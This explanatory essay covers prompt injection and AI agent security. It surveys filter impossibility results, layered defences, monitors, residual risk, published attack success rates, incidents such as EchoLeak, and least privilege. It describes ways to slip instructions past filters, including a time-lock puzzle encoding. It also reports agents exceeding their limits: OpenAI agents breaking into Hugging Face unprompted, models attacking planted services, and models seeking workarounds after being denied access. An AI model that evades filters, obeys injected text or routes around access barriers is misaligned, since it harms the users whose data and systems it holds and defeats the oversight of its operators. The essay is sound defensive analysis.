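Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't technically apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects every program it can't verify. Such a filter would let no malware through, but it would reject many useful programs.

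The second argument covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can encode its output on request, that the recipient may know a code the filter lacks, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Suppose the filter permits "The weather is fine" and forbids "The budget is four million." The model and the recipient might be using a code that swaps the two sentences, so "The weather is fine" could carry the forbidden content, and the filter has to forbid it too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so a consistent filter must permit either everything or nothing.

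That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Models make mistakes when they encode text, although a code interpreter can prevent many of them. A filter that can read the conversation as well as the output might find the encoding instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result does not cover such filters. The result still matters for an agent that handles confidential data. If an injection made the office assistant encode the budget before emailing it, a filter that searched outgoing mail for budget figures could miss it, but a rule on who may receive email would still apply.

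Even a filter that permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", can leak forbidden text. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a user asks for the text one binary digit at a time. Twenty such answers can identify any whole number up to about a million. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat output filtering as a security problem and use methods such as access control.

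Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that examine a prompt before the model receives it. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, as a small classifier does. The proof constructs an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve.
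2. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits. A language model normally uses random draws to choose its words, and the attacker substitutes these digits for the draws. The result is an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.
4. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

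The puzzle's maker picks two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Cryptographers assume that nobody can speed this up without knowing the primes, even with many computers. The maker knows them and can get the answer faster by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

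In a small example, *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver who knows only that *n* = 77 must do ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker calculates that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and gets the answer from 2^4 = 16. A real puzzle uses very large primes and a *t* chosen so that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter does not.

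This proves that there are models no fast filter can protect. It doesn't prove that any deployed model is one of them, because the model in the proof is designed to find and solve such puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real thefts before, citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that cost over $60 million in 2016. That precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but not evidence that language models will fail in the same way. In practice, a more likely failure is that a small filter can't interpret a text, perhaps in a rare language, that the larger model can.

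The theorem also doesn't cover a judge as powerful as the model it guards. Ball and colleagues object that such a judge would itself need to be made safe, and that a company with a trustworthy model that powerful could use it instead of the untrusted one. Another of their theorems covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. This theorem is even more artificial, because its proof constructs both a special model and a special standard of harm that the filter cannot consult. All of these results concern filters outside the model, so they don't cover checks on the model's internal computations.

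*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before passing it on, can't make every prompt safe if it preserves the usefulness of safe prompts and its output changes only gradually as the prompt changes. Such a wrapper must let through unchanged at least one prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict, output filters, combinations of defences or human review. It therefore has little bearing on PromptGuard 2, which blocks what it flags.

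These theorems rule out a perfect filter for all models and all programs, but they don't show how often a real detector will fail. Rice's theorem also applies to virus scanners, which still stop a great deal of malware. The identical messages and the results of adaptive attacks are better evidence about the toolkits now on sale, because they don't depend on unlimited memory or a specially built model.

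### Better models and stronger detectors

One reply is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the ranking is learned behaviour, and as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a model trained never to do something will avoid it only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context.

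Telling a model to be careful provides less assurance than the wording suggests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents whose standing instructions were to reject unauthorised requests. Four were still vulnerable to at least one attack that took them outside their assigned roles.

A detector's error rate differs from the small probabilities that security engineers accept elsewhere, because it depends on which texts the attacker chooses. An attacker might guess a 128-bit encryption key at the first attempt, but if the key is random, the chance is one in 2^128 whatever strategy the attacker uses. If a detector missed only one attack in a billion, even when attackers adapted to it, the lack of a formal guarantee would hardly matter for an office assistant. The published defences that adaptive attackers broke missed far more attacks than that.

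### Several layers together

Another reply is to combine defences so that each catches attacks the others miss. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

If the detectors' failures are related, the calculation has to use the rate at which each detector misses attacks that got past the earlier ones. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of attacks, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of the attacks that get past both. The combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%, which is forty times the 0.1% expected if each detector independently missed 10%.

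Detectors can easily share weaknesses. Their developers may have trained them on the same public attacks or built them from the same model, and an unfamiliar language may confuse them all. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by looking for a text that gets past every detector.

Meta's AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how well two layers work together. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 cut the attack success rate from 7.5% to 1.75%, so AlignmentCheck missed about 23% of the attacks that had succeeded against PromptGuard 2 alone. On Meta's simulated tasks, it missed just under 20% of all attacks. The two miss rates are close, which is what we would expect if the checks failed independently. However, the tests used different attacks, and nobody was trying to defeat both checks.

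Layers are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different information. For example, a well-worded message may fool a text detector but still be rejected because it lacks a valid signature. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, agents had to sign their messages cryptographically, and recipients quarantined any message without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of injections passed between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A separate monitoring agent looked for unusual patterns of communication and caught 84% of attempts to spread an injection through the group. Some attacks still succeeded with all four of the paper's defences in place.

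Even independent layers can't guarantee protection. If the combined layers miss 0.1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 separate attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. False alarms also accumulate. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 3%. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude from their survey that defences designed for a single point rarely combine well, though they still recommend using several kinds.

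### Separating data from instructions

A more ambitious reply is that researchers might develop a model with separate channels for instructions and data, which current models lack. The theorems above don't rule this out, and it would remove the most direct form of prompt injection. But it would not solve the auditor case, because "Our auditors have moved" is a factual claim, and a false claim can mislead even an agent that never takes instructions from its data.

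Developers can also put the security boundary around the model. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what one such design can achieve. In this design, a trusted planner uses the user's request to fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model then carries out steps such as summarising an email, and a monitor allows or refuses each tool call.

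Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but whose model never follows untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use an injection to distinguish two possible values of the user's secret data that some input to the reference agent would not also distinguish. In other words, injections must not create new leaks. Small test cases show how the definition works:

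| Agent | Injected instruction | Safeguard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises an email and holds an account number | Fetch a web address containing the number | None against this call | Leaks |
| The same | The same | Monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email | Secure |
| The same | The same | Tags mark the email as data | Leaks unless the model respects the tags |
| Sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting | Send the calendar | None against this call | Secure, because a genuine request reveals the same thing |
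| The same, but also holds a password reset code | Send the code as well | None against this call | Leaks |

The main theorem generalises the second row. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the agent's first read of untrusted content by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, which doesn't require detecting the injection. The model may treat any text as an instruction, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

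The guarantee is real but narrow. It assumes that every call goes through the monitor and that the attacker cannot see refusals or the timing of the agent's steps. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as an injection that makes an agent delete files. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as the office assistant's does. Even with a fixed plan, the assistant would lose its email tool as soon as it read the inbox, so it could no longer send the budget to the colleague who asked for it. This lost work does not count as a fault under the definition, because the reference agent has the same monitor.

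The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose an agent is meant to tell anyone who guesses a secret number whether the guess is right. For any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them, so the agent still counts as secure even if an injection makes it reveal the number outright. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

### What a monitor can guarantee

The theorem succeeds where detectors fail because it concerns what the agent does, not what a text means. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider had already worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor observes a program's steps as they happen and stops the program just before it breaks a rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

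Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up at a definite point in a single run. Schneider gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that permits everything and switches to the other when the program reads a file, after which it blocks any attempt to send. Rules about who may use which resource are also enforceable, because the forbidden operation is itself the violation.

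A monitor cannot exactly enforce a rule that no secret may influence an outgoing message. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Monitors can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary, such as a ban on sending anything at all. Withdrawing tools works this way in Dongol's theorem. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service, because stopping a program doesn't make it deliver the service.

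Monitors also combine more predictably than detectors. According to Schneider, two monitors used together enforce both of their rules exactly, and this doesn't depend on their failures being independent. The guarantee holds only if each monitor receives every relevant step, the program can't tamper with the monitor, and the monitor can stop the program in time. Whoever writes the rule must also identify every way of performing the forbidden action. For example, the travel agent in Meta's scenario could leak the user's data without an email tool by putting the data in a web address.

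Under those conditions, a monitor can guarantee that a particular tool is never called, but not that every malicious text is recognised, because the agent's steps don't show whether the auditors have really moved. The claim that no toolkit can guarantee protection against every vulnerability is therefore well supported, but a toolkit can still guarantee some properties. A rule against emailing outside addresses would stop the assistant from emailing the October budget to the false auditors even if every detector passed their message, though it would also stop the assistant from sending it to the real ones.

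## The risk that remains once an agent is deployed

Risk managers call the risk before any safeguards inherent risk, and the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards residual risk. For the office assistant, the inherent risk covers every way an injected email or an honest mistake could do harm. The residual risk covers whatever can still get past the detectors, the rules and the people who check the assistant's work. No test can show that the residual risk is zero, and David C tells security teams that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" whatever product they buy.

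Risk has two parts, likelihood and impact. Suppose a company estimates that its assistant has a 2% chance per year of leaking a confidential file and that a leak would cost $500,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A 0.01% annual chance of losing $100 million has the same expected loss but could bankrupt the company, so the company needs to know both numbers, not just their product.

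An accepted risk is one that someone with the authority to decide has examined and agreed to bear. A finance director might accept that the assistant will sometimes send a file to the wrong colleague. An unknown risk is one that nobody has identified, for example because nobody has noticed that the calendar tool can also attach files. It is still part of the residual risk, because the harm can happen, but no estimate includes it and nobody has agreed to bear it.

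Risk estimates can rise after deployment. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### Repeated attempts

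Suppose an outsider keeps emailing the office assistant, each time with a hidden instruction to forward the budget. An attempt succeeds only if the detector misses it, the model obeys it and no rule blocks the resulting email. Call the probability of all that *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

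1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker could easily make 300 attempts. To keep the chance of success below 5% over those 300 attempts, the company would need a *p* of about 0.017%, or one in 5,800.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Imagine ten companies with differently configured assistants. Nine of the assistants never obey the outsider, and the tenth does so 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on an assistant picked at random succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because only the tenth assistant ever obeys. If that assistant is the one picked, its company will almost certainly lose its budget. Whenever *p* varies from target to target, the chance of at least one success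 is lower than the average *p* would suggest. This is because the chance that all *k* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*k*, curves upwards as a function of *p*, so its average over many targets is higher than its value at the average *p*.

Published tests show the effect. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often models follow instructions planted in the content they process. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an Anthropic model from late 2025. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which gives results for two later models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The fourth column in the table is calculated from the formula.

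| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula predicts, although rounding could explain part of the gap for Opus 5. The gap for Opus 4.5 is small at ten attempts and large at 100, as we would expect if attacks succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and almost never in others.

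Attackers differ as much as targets do. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models in a public contest in November 2026, and 2.8% of those attempts broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 entrants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. The contest included attacks other than hidden instructions, and many entrants may have given up early, but the results still show that a company's risk depends on who tries to attack it.

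### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If the attacker does learn from them, *p* rises from one attempt to the next. Suppose it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time, reaching 10% on the tenth attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then about 43%, compared with about 10% if *p* had stayed at 1%.

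OpenAI has built GPT-Red, an attack model that learns by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. In a copy of a public contest, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, whereas human testers had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). After practising on a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent, GPT-Red attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of one item to $0.50, listing an expensive new item at the same price and cancelling another customer's order.

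David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal it while it is in progress. But the company's logs won't record most of these failures if the attackers practise on a copy of its assistant instead of the assistant itself.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models, which their developers don't release for download, with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker reacted to the model's answers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the attack success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations for GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

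For Amazon's three models, the rate fell, in one case from 64.9% to 30.9%. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after one, so extra turns can't make a capable attacker weaker. The fall must therefore come from differences between the two sets of attacks, which may also explain some of the rises. Cisco's attackers also saw every answer, as a chatbot's user does. The tactics listed in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), such as rewording a request after a refusal, depend on that feedback. But an outsider who emails the office assistant may learn only whether the budget arrives.

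### Current measurements

Developers now publish much better results than they did a year ago, but the numbers depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test on 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, which covered coding, tool use and computer use. With safeguards on, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

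Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Astra's rate in OpenAI's comparison is more than four times as high, but the companies used different sets of attacks. Sol appears in both comparisons, and its rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's, or about 1.35 times as high. That difference is much smaller than the one between Astra and Opus 5, so Opus 5 may well be more robust, but only a test of both models on the same attacks could show by how much.

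OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, but it is the only source for the results. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test favours Astra, just as familiar prompts favoured IBM's simple classifiers. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count success differently, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's figure is optimistic.

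Browser results look better still. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is again the developer's own test, and it concerns Anthropic's own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent will meet, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

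Part of the improvement comes from safeguards around the model. In an earlier browser test with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company that connects the same model to its own software may not get the same protection.

The task matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no added safeguards. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. An operator who reads only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an assistant that navigates web pages.

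Gray Swan also publishes its own results, and says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that companies can run on their own computers, had the highest, at 94.3%. Gray Swan has some ties to the developers, however. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with staff from British and American government testing bodies, co-wrote the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on one of its injection contests.

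These rates estimate what happens once somebody attacks. They don't give the probability that a particular company will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of OpenAI's figures. To estimate that probability, an operator also needs to know how often attacks arrive and how good they are.

*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google searched an archive of billions of web pages and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google also found pranks, such as an instruction to write like a bird, and harmless advice to AI tools. In a separate search, the security company Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction prepared for any agent able to make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. For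 now, most agents probably meet cruder attacks than the ones Gray Swan selected, but an agent that reads thousands of pages a day may meet many of them.

### What autonomy adds

An agent may act many times before anyone checks its work, so the amount of harm depends on how fast it acts and how long people take to notice. If an agent sends 40 customers an hour the wrong price list and a manager spots the error after three hours, 120 customers have it. The manager could catch the error by approving each message before it is sent, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that users may click through such requests without reading them, which can create an illusion of oversight.

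Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent handles each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Some mistakes do no damage, and an agent can correct others. But if the assistant picks last year's budget on step three, every later step that uses those figures may produce a wrong result, even if the assistant makes no further mistakes.

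Persistent memory, which keeps information from one task to the next, can make a single failure last for months. Suppose an injected email leads an assistant to record a false bank account for a supplier. Deleting the email doesn't delete the record, and the assistant may use the account when an invoice arrives months later. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can act on such information long after the original source is gone. An investigator would have to search the memory as well as the recent mail.

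When an agent has access to several systems, a failure in one can reach another. A prompt injection in an email might cause an assistant that can only read mail to write a misleading summary. If the assistant can also open the company drive and send messages, the same email can lead to a leak of company files.

Some harm involves no attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks in simulated email, messaging, project management and sales software, and counted the runs that ended in an unintended outcome. It made the tasks hard on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could still be done safely. It ran them with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation, which is the default for its customers.

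| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than Sol. The policy helped both models overall, but it made no clear difference to how often Astra disclosed data. This may be because a model can recognise a purchase and ask about it, but doesn't know there is anything to ask about when it attaches the wrong file.

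These rates apply to tasks that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so they would be far too high for ordinary work. But even a low rate can produce many unintended outcomes if there are enough tasks. If a company gave its assistants 1,000 tasks a day and only one in a hundred was as hard as OpenAI's, a 3% rate would produce about 75 unintended outcomes in a year of 250 working days.

### Demonstrated flaws and actual incidents

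Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail, files and chats. The details below come from OrcaRouter (2026), which sells a firewall for AI agents. An outsider sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email, it followed the instructions, gathered confidential material from all three, and put it in the web address of an image. The image loaded automatically, which sent the material to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

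EchoLeak was possible because the same model received text from a stranger and the company's confidential files, and also had a way to send data out. A rule about who may receive email would not stop this attack, because the data does not leave by email. EchoLeak is best treated as a demonstrated flaw with a severe potential impact. OrcaRouter presents it as a real theft of corporate data in June 2025, but the disclosure of a flaw shows only that an attack is possible, and a vendor's press release is weak evidence that anyone carried it out.

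OrcaRouter also describes a 2026 flaw, since patched by Microsoft, that let a tampered field in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, make Copilot email customer data to an attacker. A safety mechanism flagged the attack, but the data was still sent. If that account is right, better detection would not have helped, because nothing blocked the action once it was flagged. Microsoft's assessors had found the same weakness in their own toolkit.

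In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any outsider directing them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on deliberately difficult problems at the time. It then tightened its controls on training and testing and built a test for similar behaviour. In this test, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest problems of the same kind and planted extra services in the surrounding software that a well-behaved model should leave alone. With maximum reasoning and no production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on those services in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although the test included only two planted services.

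Both the incident and the test involved hacking tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do something similar. A milder form does appear in office work. OpenAI tested its models in professional settings, starting each run just after the model had met a barrier, such as a message denying access. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the system controls that might have stopped the models. Still, an assistant that can't open the salary folder may look for a copy somewhere else, even if nobody has attacked it.

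### The operator's decision

An operator can reduce a residual risk further, pass some of the cost to an insurer or supplier, accept the risk, or avoid it by not deploying the agent. The choice is easier if the operator starts with impact, since the likelihood is so uncertain. David C suggests estimating the worst impact of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model's output controls. With the office assistant, an attacker could read the manager's mail and the company drive and send any of it to anyone.

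If the company could survive that outcome, the decision depends on how likely it is, and recent progress matters a great deal. Cutting an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts from 27.0% to 8.5% could make an assistant worth using where a leak would be embarrassing but cheap to repair. If the outcome would ruin the company, neither rate is low enough, and both vary with the test, the task and the attacker.

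A company should compare an agent's risk with that of the arrangement it replaces. A human assistant can also fall for a fake message from the auditors, so refusing to use an agent doesn't eliminate the risk. But a message that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on many others with the same model and settings, while human errors are usually less correlated. A company that runs 500 copies should therefore consider what would happen if they all failed in the same week.

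If the risk is still too high, the operator can reduce the impact by narrowing what the agent may do. That may leave the agent unable to do its job. David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. In that case, the operator of an assistant that pays invoices could let the model draft each payment and have an employee check the account number against the supplier's contract before deciding whether to release the money.

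## What least privilege means and why it is the proposed fallback

The principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*). A privilege, or permission, is an action on a resource that a system will carry out at someone's request, such as reading a particular folder or sending email from a particular account. A company applies the principle when it lets a model draft payments but has an employee decide whether to release them.

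Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers that many people share. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings but cannot print a passenger list. If the police ask a clerk for the list, the clerk has to refer the request to a manager. They say the main benefit of such limits is that an accident or error does less damage. Another is that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

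Two of their other principles make least privilege workable. "Fail-safe defaults" means a system refuses anything not expressly permitted. If a company forgets to list a colleague among the people its office assistant may email, the colleague complains and someone corrects the list. If the company lists forbidden recipients instead and forgets one, it may not notice until a file has leaked. "Complete mediation" means software checks every access. An assistant violates this principle if its email tool checks recipients but its calendar tool sends invitations with attachments to anyone.

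Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because someone must first decide what its task requires. Answering colleagues who want the October budget requires access to the inbox and one file, and the ability to email a few people, but "Help me with my office work" could require almost anything. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an ordinary phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task isn't known until a user describes it. If a programmer asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished, the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system can safely work out the new permissions after clearing the context, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If the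 context is kept, text from strangers in it could influence which permissions are chosen.

Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles "serve best as warnings", not absolute rules. It makes sense to treat least privilege for agents the same way, because nobody can specify the exact minimum permissions for an open-ended task. A permission that no likely task needs is still a clear sign of a problem.

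### The confused deputy

A program can also use its own permission on behalf of a user who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. Engineers later made the compiler collect usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the records.

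Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of whoever was running it, and couldn't indicate which it was using for a given file. The code its authors wrote was correct until someone else gave the compiler the licence.

Least privilege would have reduced the damage. If the compiler's licence had covered only the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

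An agent that reads strangers' email fits Hardy's description closely. The office assistant can open the manager's mail and files, while the outsider can only send a message. If the model follows that message, the assistant uses the manager's access for the outsider's purpose. The mail server can't tell whether the manager or the outsider prompted an email, because the assistant logs in with the same valid account either way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't in itself establish which actions are authorised.

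An LLM agent differs from Tymshare's compiler in a way that makes the problem worse. The compiler could use one capability for the statistics and another for the debugging output, because its code treated the two as separate jobs. A language model doesn't separate jobs this way, so nothing reliably ties each tool call to the person who wanted it. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less harmful.

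### Sandboxes, approvals and least autonomy

Several other safeguards also restrict what an agent can do and are easy to confuse with least privilege, but a company can adopt any of them without it.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains the effects of whatever runs inside it. A coding agent can delete every file in a sandbox without affecting the company's files outside it. But if a developer stores the password to the customer database in the sandbox, the agent gains access to the database that the isolation does not limit. A sandbox helps enforce least privilege only if someone also controls what goes into it.

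Separation of duties divides a sensitive action between parties so that neither can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys, so no single deception is enough to open it. For example, an agent might draft payments that only an employee can release. Dividing the action between two copies of the same model would give much weaker protection, because one well-written message might deceive both.

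With human approval, the agent keeps the tool, but a person must agree before the agent uses it, so the protection depends on how closely that person pays attention. Withholding the tool from the agent avoids this dependence.

Least agency, or least autonomy, limits what an agent may decide as well as what it may access. Suppose two assistants can send email to colleagues. One writes only when the manager names a recipient, and the other chooses whom to write to and when. They have the same permissions, but the second has more autonomy, so instructions injected into an email can misdirect it in more ways.

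Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, uses the term in a different sense and focuses on the authority an agent can reach through others. An assistant that can't open the salary folder may still be able to approve other people's requests to open it, or it may save a file that a second agent reads and acts on. A review that examines one agent's permissions at a time can miss both.

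Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the company at the top, departments below it and folders below those. He scores the distance between two different resources as:

2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources. He then multiplies the result by a number from 1 to 2 that depends on how sensitive the resources are. Before that adjustment, two folders in the finance department (*D* = 1) are 1/8 apart, and a marketing folder and a finance folder, which share only the company (*D* = 0), are 1/2 apart.

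Suppose the office assistant can write to marketing folders and one shared folder, and a payments agent reads the shared folder and the finance folders. Both agents use the shared folder, and the greatest distance between anything the assistant can write and anything the payments agent can read is at least 1/2. If the company's threshold for concern is 1/4, Parisel counts the payments agent's powers as part of the assistant's "effective autonomy". The assistant has no payment tool, but a false invoice it saves in the shared folder could still lead to a payment.

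The score identifies arrangements worth reviewing, based on a threshold the company has to choose itself. It doesn't show that data will flow between the agents. Parisel presents the method as an addition to ordinary access control. That is the right way to use it, because a company needs a list of each agent's permissions before it can work out how they combine.

### Rules proposed for agents

Least privilege doesn't tell a developer which permissions to remove when an agent reads untrusted text, so practitioners have proposed simpler rules.

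NVIDIA tells developers to treat the model as a web browser under the user's complete control. To apply this rule, they should ask whether they would deliberately expose the same resource to the internet through the same interface. Every call carries the user's own authorisation, so an agent may look up a database record only if its user is allowed to read that record.

Security specialists Gee Rittenhouse of AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute want companies to filter search results by the user's permissions before the results reach the model's context, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026). An instruction in the prompt to withhold some of the results isn't enough, because a user may get the model to ignore the instruction.

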